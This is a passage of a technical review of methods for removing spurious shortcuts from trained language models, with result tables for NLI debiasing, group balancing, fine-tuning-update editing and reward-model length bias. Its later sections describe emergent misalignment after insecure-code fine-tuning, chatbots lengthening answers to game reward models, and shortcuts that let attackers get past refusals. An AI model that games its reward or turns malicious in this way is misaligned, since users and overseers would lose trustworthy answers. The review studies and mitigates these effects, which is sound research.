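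A TinyBERT trained on the whole dataset chooses the pairs. The examples to which it gives a wrong label with a probability of at least 0.6 are probably anti-biased. For each training example, the method draws the vector towards the 150 least similar of these anti-biased examples that share its label. It pushes the vector away from examples with other labels, including the one that looks most similar to TinyBERT and so probably contains the same cue. A contradiction with "not" in the hypothesis, for instance, should move away from an entailed pair with "not" and towards contradictions without it. With z for the vectors, the loss for example i is

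L_DCT = −(1/|S⁺|) · Σ_j log( e^(z_i·z_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(z_i·z_k/τ) )

where j runs over the set S⁺ of examples to approach, k runs over the examples to avoid, and the temperature τ is 0.04. The total loss is 0.9 times the ordinary cross-entropy plus 0.1 times L_DCT.

The table shows the results for BERT on MultiNLI. The same TinyBERT served as the bias-only model for every method.

| Method | Overlap, compression | Subsequence, compression | Negation, compression | MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
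|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

DCT was the only method that made the cues harder to extract, including on SNLI and FEVER. It also kept its accuracy on the ordinary data of all three datasets. On FEVER-Symmetric it scored 63.3%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training and 62.2% for product of experts.

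Much of the cue information remains. A probe detected overlap with 85.4% accuracy, down from 88.8%, and the compression score of 2.79 is well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured in BERT before fine-tuning. DCT beat the product by only one point on HANS, while changing the 0.6 threshold moved HANS accuracy by up to 3.4 points, and Lyu and colleagues used the threshold that did best on HANS. DCT and the product therefore reached nearly the same robustness, although they moved extractability in opposite directions. DCT has a clearer advantage on MultiNLI, where the product loses 2.6 points of accuracy.

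### A 2025 comparison of ten methods

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, repeated the probing with more methods. Their own method, InterpoLL, trains a TinyBERT and treats the examples it misclassifies as anti-biased. During the main model's training, it replaces the vector of each remaining example i with a mixture

z_i = (1 − λ) · f(x_i) + λ · f(x_j)

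where f is the encoder, x_j is a random anti-biased example with the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The mixture dilutes the cue in example i without making its label wrong. The table shows six of the ten methods and ordinary training.

| Method | Overlap, compression | Subsequence, compression | Negation, compression | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
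| Deep feature reweighting | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 72.3 |
| Group DRO | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 72.5 |
| TinyBERT as weak learner | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 71.8 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 69.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 71.9 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75.6 |

The results confirm that product of experts and confidence regularization make cues more extractable. However, the row for product of experts is identical to that of a method not shown here, including the standard deviations, so one of the two may be a copying error. Across all ten methods, the correlation between overlap compression and HANS accuracy is about −0.5, opposite in sign to the one Mendelson and Belinkov found. Ten methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but the link between robustness and extractability appears to depend on which methods are compared.

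InterpoLL has the lowest scores, but they barely differ from those of ordinary training. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final layer, so its representation should be the same as the ordinary model's, but its scores still differ by up to 0.1. InterpoLL's scores for overlap and negation are only 0.2 lower than ordinary training's, and the standard deviations are 0.2 to 0.3. The evidence that InterpoLL improves accuracy on HANS is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces extractability. It gained 13 points on HANS and lost only 0.3 on MultiNLI. It also helped larger models, raising the HANS accuracy of T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 84.5%. Korakakis and colleagues did not examine whether suppressing the cues also changed other information in the representation.

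## Controlled tests of when debiasing works

On real data, researchers can test a debiased model only on the cues they know about, and nobody has a complete list for any dataset. A better score on HANS could therefore come from better use of the text or from reliance on a cue HANS does not cover. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, avoided this problem by building datasets in which they placed the cues themselves.

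### Six tasks with two cues each

In all six tasks, the model reads a pair of texts and chooses one of two labels. Three tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, to limit what a model could already know from pretraining, and three use English sentences.

| Task | What decides the label | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first sequence starts with a larger number than the second | 5,000 |
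| Sum | Whether the first five numbers add up to more in the first sequence than in the second | 5,000 |
| Factorization | Whether the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13 | 5,000 |
| Lexical inference | Whether two otherwise identical sentences differ by a synonym or an antonym | 2,808 |
| Logical inference | Whether a list of people makes a statement with "and" and "or" true | 20,000 |
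| Commonsense inference | Which of two people a pronoun refers to | 2,080 |

The targeted cue is a single word or number. In the number tasks, a "1" in either sequence appears with one label and a "2" with the other. In lexical inference, the sentences normally begin "What the group hate most", but some entailed pairs use "like" instead of "hate", and some non-entailed pairs use "love".

The hidden cue depends on whether the two texts match. In the number tasks, matching last numbers go with one label and matching second-to-last numbers with the other. In lexical inference, both sentences of an entailed pair may start with the same extra phrase, such as "What we think", while the sentences of a non-entailed pair start with different phrases.

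Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT normally and with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. The bias-only probabilities depended only on the targeted cue and were 0.5 for each label when an example lacked it. The debiasing objectives therefore used accurate information about the targeted cue and no information about the other cue.

The main measure is agreement, which is how often the model chooses the label that a cue suggests on test examples containing that cue. In the test data, the cues are unrelated to the correct label, so a model that ignores a cue scores about 0.5 and one that always follows it scores 1. A separate test set without either cue measures how well the model does the task itself. Results are averages over five random seeds.

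### The switch to the hidden cue

With ordinary training, agreement with the targeted cue was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and product of experts lowered it to between 0.47 and 0.50 on every task, so both methods did what they were designed to do. But agreement with the hidden cue rose:

| Agreement with the hidden cue | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
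|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Factorization | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Lexical inference | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logical inference | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The problem is clearest in factorization. Agreement with the targeted cue fell from 0.979 to 0.50, while agreement with the hidden cue rose from 0.687 to 0.99. Accuracy on examples without cues was about 50% before and after debiasing. The model never learned the task and replaced one shortcut with another. Accuracy on a challenge set for the targeted cue would still have improved, because the model no longer followed that cue to wrong answers.

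Clark and colleagues' derivation of the product of experts helps explain the switch. The method trains the main model to predict the label from everything the bias-only model does not cover, which here includes the hidden cue. In ordinary training, the targeted cue already predicts many labels, so the model gains less from learning a second shortcut. Once the objective removes the benefit of using the targeted cue, the hidden cue is often the easiest signal left.

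Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, but only reweighting and product of experts did so on all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased reliance on three tasks and reduced it on the other three. It also removed less of the targeted cue, with an agreement of 0.68 on commonsense inference.

The switch was most complete on factorization and commonsense inference, which BERT could not learn, and smallest on the greater-number task, where BERT was about 94% accurate without cues. It depended on the debiasing method as well as task difficulty. On the sum task, reweighting and product of experts were about equally accurate without cues (80% and 81%), but agreement with the hidden cue was 0.90 for reweighting and 0.63 for product of experts.

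Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three English tasks with a newer model, DeBERTa-large, and found largely similar behaviour. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiment on real data, training against hypothesis-only cues slightly lowered BERT's HANS accuracy. This is also consistent with a switch, but the difference is too small to be good evidence.

### When removing the cue helps

In a second experiment, the datasets contained only the targeted cue. This is the ideal case for debiasing, because the model has no other planted shortcut to switch to. The table gives accuracy on examples without the cue.

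| Accuracy without the cue (%) | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Sum | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorization | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

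Debiasing clearly improved accuracy only on the greater-number task, where reweighting raised it from 86.7% to 95.5%. This gain is less certain because ordinary training reached 94.5% on the same task when the data contained both cues. On the sum task, product of experts lowered accuracy by more than 15 points.

However, accuracy without the cue understates the benefit of debiasing. On logical inference, the ordinary model solved 99.9% of the examples without the cue, but followed the cue 98.5% of the time when it was present. Confidence regularization reduced agreement with the cue to 48% and kept accuracy without the cue at 99.6%, so the model probably solved most of the examples with the cue too.

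Factorization and commonsense inference stayed close to 50%, and Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing cannot teach a model a task it is unable to learn. They measured difficulty with the online code, the description-length method that Mendelson and Belinkov applied to probes. Encoding the test labels took 3,877 bits for the greater-number task, 7,180 for the sum task, and 16,426 for factorization. The factorization figure is about one bit for each of the 16,417 test examples, so the model had found no pattern.

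The measure is not very informative for the three English tasks, which had only 476 test examples each. All three took between 461 and 480 bits, even though BERT solved logical inference almost perfectly after training on 20,000 examples. The failure on commonsense inference may also be due to the small training set of 2,080 examples. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the similar pronoun questions in WinoGrande after training on about 41,000 examples.

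### Filtering compared with the training objectives

Ravichander and colleagues compared the three objectives with filtering on lexical inference, the only task for which they report this test. Each cue now predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and the filter deleted every example that contained the targeted cue. A real filter would have to find those examples first, so the test favors filtering.

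They varied three properties of the training data:

- **Frequency of biased examples.** As the cue became more common, filtering lost more accuracy than any other method. With the cue in 80% of the 2,808 examples, for instance, only about 560 remain.
- **Size of the dataset.** Reweighting and product of experts ignored the targeted cue better as the dataset grew from 1/64 of its full size, or about 44 examples. Filtering kept the cue out at every size, because the model never saw it.
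- **Label noise.** As the share of wrong labels grew from 10% to 50%, the ordinary model and confidence regularization relied more on the targeted cue. The other methods relied more on the hidden cue, and filtering relied on it most.

Confidence regularization did worse than the other methods in many of these conditions, and sometimes barely better than ordinary training. Product of experts and reweighting often behaved alike. The harm from losing data is consistent with the AFLite results on SNLI, where training on a random subset as small as the filtered one gave worse results on HANS than training on the full dataset.

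Ravichander and colleagues list several limits of their study. The data is tightly controlled and largely synthetic, and every label is correct except in the noise test. Each dataset has at most two cues, whereas a real one may have many. They targeted a specific cue, although they argue that it could stand for the whole class of cues that a weak learner picks up. Pretraining may have taught the models unexpected links between words, so the researchers used numbers as well as English. They studied only supervised training, so the results may not apply to models that learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

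### Rare anti-biased examples

Real datasets also differ from these because they usually contain a few natural examples that contradict each cue. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that these examples explain much of why pretrained models do better on challenge sets. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI in which every hypothesis word also appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, probably because the two groups matched words differently.

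Without any special training objective, larger models and models with more pretraining did better on HANS. A BERT network trained from scratch scored 49.9%, pretrained BERT-base 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. Tu and colleagues then retrained the models after deleting the non-entailed pairs with the highest word overlap from the training data. With 6.4% of the data deleted, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples made little difference. Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare examples, but it did not let them work out the right rule without those examples. Reif and Schwartz later got a similar result by removing anti-biased examples from MultiNLI.

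Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data levelled off after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on high-overlap non-entailed pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levels off can therefore leave a model more dependent on the cue than longer training would.

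How many rare examples a model needs depends on how complicated they are. Quora Question Pairs has 247 non-duplicates that contain exactly the same words in a different order, but RoBERTa-base still scored only 42.6% on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

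### Auxiliary tasks

Tu and colleagues suggest training on several related datasets at once when there are too few anti-biased examples. The datasets share one BERT network, and each has its own final classifier. For MultiNLI, the auxiliary data was SNLI, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS. For Quora Question Pairs, it was MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary data, one task | Ordinary data, several tasks | Challenge set, one task | Challenge set, several tasks |
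|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on MultiNLI and HANS | 84.5 | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI and HANS | 87.4 | 86.4 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT on Quora and PAWS | 90.8 | 91.3 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base on Quora and PAWS | 91.5 | 91.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Scores on PAWS rose by 9 to 10 points, with no loss on ordinary data. On HANS, BERT improved but RoBERTa did not, perhaps because RoBERTa could already learn enough from the rare examples in MultiNLI. Nearly all of BERT's gain came from the lexical overlap heuristic, which accounts for 85% of the 727 pairs.

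The improvement still depended on anti-biased examples in the main dataset. When Tu and colleagues deleted 228 of these examples from the 364,000 training pairs in Quora Question Pairs, BERT's PAWS accuracy with auxiliary tasks fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% it reached without those tasks. Deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, and deleting the 727 high-overlap pairs from the auxiliary MultiNLI data had about as little effect. The auxiliary tasks helped the network learn more from a few anti-biased examples but did not replace those examples.

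### Deleting or down-weighting the majority

When a training set contains only a few anti-biased examples, a researcher can give them more influence by raising their weight or by deleting examples from the larger groups. Both methods balance the groups, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed that their effects differ in overparameterized networks, which have more than enough capacity to fit every training example.

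They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men, and reweighted the groups so that each contributed equally to the loss. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the network grew, its training error fell to zero and its average test error fell, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a network has to memorize. Suppose that 2,700 of 3,000 training examples follow the cue, 300 contradict it, and the true feature gives the wrong answer on 30% of all examples. A network has to memorize 300 examples if it uses the cue and 900 if it uses the true feature. Training favours the solution that requires less memorization, so the network uses the cue. Giving more weight to the 300 contradicting examples changes neither number. Deleting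 all but 300 of the examples that follow the cue leaves 600 in total, of which the network has to memorize 300 if it uses the cue but only 180 if it uses the true feature.

When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, long training without regularization leads to the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary is the same whatever positive weights the examples have, but deleting examples can move it.

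In the hair-colour experiment, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photos had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all of them, and the two had about the same average error. The evidence came from images and artificial data, not text. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) argues from theory that deletion beats ordinary training when the data has tails (rare extreme values), as in a normal distribution, but makes no difference for distributions without tails, such as the uniform.

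Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested deletion and reweighting on text by fine-tuning BERT. Deletion cut every group to the size of the smallest, and reweighting sampled each group equally often.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Reweighting the groups | 69.6 | 72.0 |
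| Deleting down to equal groups | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Deletion and reweighting performed about equally well on both datasets. On MultiNLI, deletion left only 9,126 of 206,175 examples (4.4%) and still slightly outperformed ordinary training on the worst group. Group DRO did far better on that group. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when the cue is rare. Only about 7% of MultiNLI hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, and most of the deleted examples did not contain any of them.

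An epoch took 5 minutes with deletion and 33 with reweighting, averaged over these two datasets and two image datasets. When the researchers turned off early stopping and used only weak regularization, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with deletion, 12 with reweighting and 10.3 with group DRO. This fits the theory that example weights stop mattering once a network fits all its training data. Reweighting with early stopping partly resembles deletion, because the network trains on the rare examples many times and never trains on many of the common ones. On the celebrity photos, the best reweighted model had trained on only 44% of the majority examples.

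Comparisons between papers need care because the terms vary. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) points out that some papers use "reweighting" to mean sampling rare examples more often, while others use "upweighting" to mean changing their weight in the loss.

All of these methods use group labels to delete majority examples at random, whereas AFLite deletes the examples it finds predictable. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* suggests that the harm from deleting predictable examples depends on their label. On FEVER, BERT often based its answer on different words from the bias-only model when the evidence supported the claim, but mostly used the same cues when the evidence refuted it. Predictable examples with supported claims may therefore be worth keeping, although BERT could be using another spurious cue in those cases.

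### How far to trust gains on challenge sets

Most of the evidence for debiasing comes from challenge sets, and scores on one of them, HANS, vary between runs of the same training method. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models that differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI development examples. But their accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

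Averaging several runs reduces the noise but still leaves much of it. With a standard deviation of 12 points for single runs, the gap between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so two equally good methods can easily differ by 8 points on those pairs. Overall HANS accuracy is more stable. Tu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.4 points for BERT, so a difference of up to about 5 points between two five-run averages could be due to chance. The 8-point gain from confidence regularization is larger than that, but many of the differences between debiasing methods are not.

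Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced the variation to the way researchers build challenge sets. Let C_i be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the accuracy on N examples is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) · Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

The first term comes from each prediction changing independently, and the second from predictions changing together. On MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and the first term alone would give 0.18. On HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but the first term alone would give only 0.10. Examples from the same HANS template are so similar that a model tends to get them all right or all wrong, so the 30,000 examples give about as precise a score as 130 unrelated ones would.

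Scores on the hard subset of SNLI, which consists of examples written by different people, had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points. A gain of 1.7 points there, like the one Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found with product of experts, can be better evidence than a gain of 4 points on HANS.

Some of the variation reflects real differences between the trained models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work split the 100 BERT models into a group that used grammar with some success and a group that treated sentences almost as bags of words. The two groups lay in separate low-loss regions, or basins, of weight space. An average over a few runs therefore depends partly on how many ended up in each basin.

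Choosing the best model on the challenge set also inflates the scores. Zhou and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each BERT run using 80% of HANS and tested it on the remaining 20%. Mean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they picked it using MultiNLI with the same training method. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty strength on the test set, which carries the same risk. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both variance terms over several runs, and using challenge sets to study models instead of as benchmarks.

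### Which conditions favour which method

The table brings together the conditions tested in these experiments. "Objectives" here means reweighting and product of experts.

| Condition | What works best | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most training examples carry a known cue | Objectives, because filtering leaves too little data | Controlled lexical inference |
| Large dataset, known cue | Objectives, which improve with more data | Controlled lexical inference |
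| Very small dataset, exactly known cue | Filtering, for keeping out that cue | Controlled lexical inference |
| Many wrong labels and a second, unknown cue | Neither, since both rely more on the second cue, filtering most of all | Controlled lexical inference |
| Large network trained until it fits all the data, with group labels | Deleting majority examples at random | Images and artificial data, with some support from text |
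| Cue in a small share of the data, with group labels | Group DRO | Negation in MultiNLI |
| Very few anti-biased examples | Auxiliary tasks or more anti-biased examples | PAWS and HANS |
| Task that the model cannot learn from the data | Neither | Factorization and commonsense inference |

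## Removing shortcuts from the fine-tuning update of large language models

Nearly all the debiasing experiments described so far used BERT or its relatives. Recent tests show that large language models can also use cues like those that SNLI's crowd workers left in their examples, even though these models learn from far more text in pretraining and people often prompt them without any task-specific training. Several new methods edit the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, instead of changing the loss or deleting data.

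### Old cues in current models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on NLI pairs after deleting every noun. They measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survived:

R = 100 · (s_deleted − c) / (s_full − c)

where s is accuracy and c is chance. On MultiNLI, OLMo 3 32B fell from 89.3% to about 72%, which gives R = 70. On Adversarial NLI, it fell from 61.6% to about 39%, or R = 19. The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% and 38%.

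The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which is old and public. To rule this out, the researchers built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitate MultiNLI's style and 148 avoid its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs that avoid the cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were kept, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that avoid the cues.

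The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and usually only one volunteer checked each pair. More importantly, the effect appears on damaged text. On intact text, the models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can draw these inferences without the cues. We cannot tell from this experiment how often a cue decides the answer when the whole text is available.

Fine-tuning can make models rely more on shortcuts. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 90% of PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers. The model answered every test question correctly when the statements fit common sense, but only 58% when the researchers swapped the events so that the statements no longer did. GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning on the task, fell from 85% to 67%, so pretraining leaves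 shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models also rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, which attackers can exploit to get past a model's refusals.

### Dropping the small components of the update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from a model that someone has already fine-tuned in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix they:

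1. Subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it.
2. Split the difference, ΔW, into components by singular value decomposition: ΔW = Σ σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ. Each component responds to one input direction v_i and writes to one output direction u_i, with strength σ_i.
3. Keep the strongest components, between 5% and 90% of them, and delete the rest.
4. Add the shortened update back to the original weights.

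They tested this on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and Quora Question Pairs. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between groups where the cue helps and groups where it misleads. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, at least one setting reduced the gap while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. The reduction ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-1B on MultiNLI to 68% for the smallest model on CivilComments. On FEVER, it was 34% for Gemma-3-1B and 44% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's abstract reports a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but 68% is about threefold.

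Deleting random components, or the strongest ones, worked worse, so it matters which components are deleted. Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning puts the task in the strong components and the shortcut in the weak ones. The singular values show no such division. They look alike across datasets, and it takes about three quarters of the components to account for 90% of the sum of their squares. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components therefore discards a large part of the update, and some of the gain may come from moving the model back towards its original weights. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

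The method should fail when the shortcut is all that fine-tuning needs to learn. The researchers tested this by putting a marker on every negative film review in a training set and on none of the positive ones. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on balanced test data, where the marker does not predict the label, while the original model scored 88%. As the researchers deleted more components, accuracy rose to 87% and the gap almost vanished, but only because the update was shrinking towards zero, so this recovery depends on a base model that can already do the task.

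### GRASP: finding a factor in one run and blocking it in the next

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted factor at the other end of the decomposition. They study factors present throughout a training set, such as a persona. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment.

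Their method, GRASP, uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the update of each matrix to a few components. It treats the gradient from each example as the sum of a part from the factor and a part from the task, and makes three assumptions:

- The factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
- The task is complex, so its average gradient is spread over many directions (r_T of them) of similar strength.
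- The pretrained model does not expect the factor to accompany the task, so the factor's average gradient (ᾱ) is much larger than the task's (‖μ‖).

Under these assumptions, the strongest component of the update lies close to the factor. If u and v are its two directions and u_S and v_S the factor's, then

|u · u_S| · |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ · √r_T) − (a noise term that shrinks with more data)

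If the factor's gradient is 5 times as large as the task's and the task spreads over 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9, ignoring the noise.

GRASP first runs an ordinary LoRA fine-tune, records u and v for each matrix, and throws the fine-tuned weights away. It then starts again from the pretrained model and removes that direction from the gradient g at every step:

g ← g − ⟨g, u·vᵀ⟩ · u·vᵀ

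The term in angle brackets measures how much of g lies along the direction. The second run can therefore change the weights in other directions but can hardly strengthen this one.

Other methods delete the factor from the model's activations. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this removes too much, because the pretrained model may need the factor for the task. The problem is the link that the training data created between the factor and the task, so GRASP keeps the pretrained weights along the factor's direction and only stops fine-tuning from adding to them. He and colleagues made a similar argument for the word "not" in NLI.

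The table compares GRASP with ordinary fine-tuning in three experiments. The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary → GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (32 billion parameters) | Misaligned answers: 4.0% → 0.0% | Vulnerable code: 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice (1.5 billion) | Misaligned answers: 2.7% → 0.5% | Match to the intended style, out of 5: 2.28 → 2.28 |
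| Right-leaning financial posts from Reddit (1.5 billion) | Right-leaning answers on other topics: 47.3% → 39.7% | Quality of financial content, out of 5: 0.77 → 0.99 |

In the code experiment, a version that found the direction from labelled answers did worse, with 3.3% of its answers misaligned after two passes through the data. On medical advice, deleting the factor from the activations at test time reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 questions. This supports leaving the factor in place.

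The misalignment tests use only eight questions, repeated 100 times each, so the medical result rests on a comparison of roughly 20 bad answers with 4. In the Reddit experiment, the model scored 1.69 on financial content before any fine-tuning, so GRASP only reduced the damage that training did to the model's performance on the task. The method also does not determine whether the strongest direction is unwanted, so someone has to inspect it and decide.

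*Shortcuts in the Tail* finds shortcuts in the weak components of the update, while GRASP finds its factor in the strongest component. Removing the weak components from GRASP's update would keep the persona and delete parts of the task. The difference may come from the data. A persona affects every example, but few MultiNLI hypotheses contain a negation word, so GRASP's first assumption fails there. The type of fine-tuning may also matter, since Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA updates did not reproduce the benefit they got from truncating full updates. Neither paper tested its method on the other's data, so a researcher with a new dataset does not know in advance whether to remove the strongest component or the weak ones.

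Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, edit the model instead of the update. They use ten examples to find the neurons that contribute most to the model's top answer, then switch off a share of them in one layer. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU rose from 44.9% to 49.7%, but accuracy on NLI rose by only 0.7 points. Finding the neurons requires no labels, but choosing the layer and the share does.

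### Causality-aware post-training

Gui and Ji change the input instead of the weights. They assume that the answer to a logic question should depend only on how the statements connect, not on the events they describe. Their method, CAPT, splits the prediction into two steps. In event estimation, GPT-4o-mini identifies the events in the question, such as "husbands set the alarm". Event intervention then replaces each event with a placeholder, and each placeholder with a random capital letter so that the letters cannot become a new cue. A smaller model is trained on the rewritten questions, and test questions are rewritten in the same way.

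The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to write out its reasoning. The anti-sense questions have swapped events. CLadder is a set of questions about cause and effect.

| Training | PrOntoQA, ordinary (%) | PrOntoQA, anti-sense (%) | CLadder, ordinary (%) | CLadder, anti-sense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 99.5 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| 100 examples with CAPT | 87.5 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
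| 90% of the data | 100.0 | 74.0 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| 90% of the data with CAPT | 99.5 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.6 |

With 100 examples, CAPT also beat GPT-4o with written-out reasoning on the anti-sense questions (80.3% on PrOntoQA and 71.2% on CLadder). On PrOntoQA, CAPT lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 12 points, but this loss nearly disappeared with more data. On CLadder, where swapping events does little harm, CAPT stopped helping once the model was trained on most of the data.

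The approach suits tasks where the content of the events is irrelevant. In NLI the content usually matters, because a model given "A" for "dogs" and "B" for "animals" can no longer infer that one implies the other.

### Length bias in reward models

If the people who compare answers to create a reward model's training data tend to prefer longer ones, the reward model learns to use length as a cue, and a chatbot trained on its scores learns to write longer answers to score higher.

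Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used the product of experts to reduce reward models' bias towards long answers. They combined a main reward model of 7 billion parameters with a bias-only model of 560 million that read noisy input. Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model made the answers of a chatbot based on Alpaca 34% longer than before, while the debiased one made them 14% longer. Human judges gave the debiased version a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary one. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three models tested but did not disappear.

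Later methods represent length explicitly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to fit the curve relating length to reward, without assuming that the relationship is linear. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) returns to an approach similar to adversarial training. A small classifier predicts from the reward model's internal representation which answer in a pair is longer, and a penalty discourages the representation from carrying that information. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 63.1% for Shen and colleagues' method and 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one benchmark, TriviaQA.

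The same study also tried filtering to remove reward models' preference for bold text. Deleting the biased pairs cut the win rate of bold answers from 89% to 49%, close to the ideal 50%, but substantially lowered accuracy on a general test of reward models.

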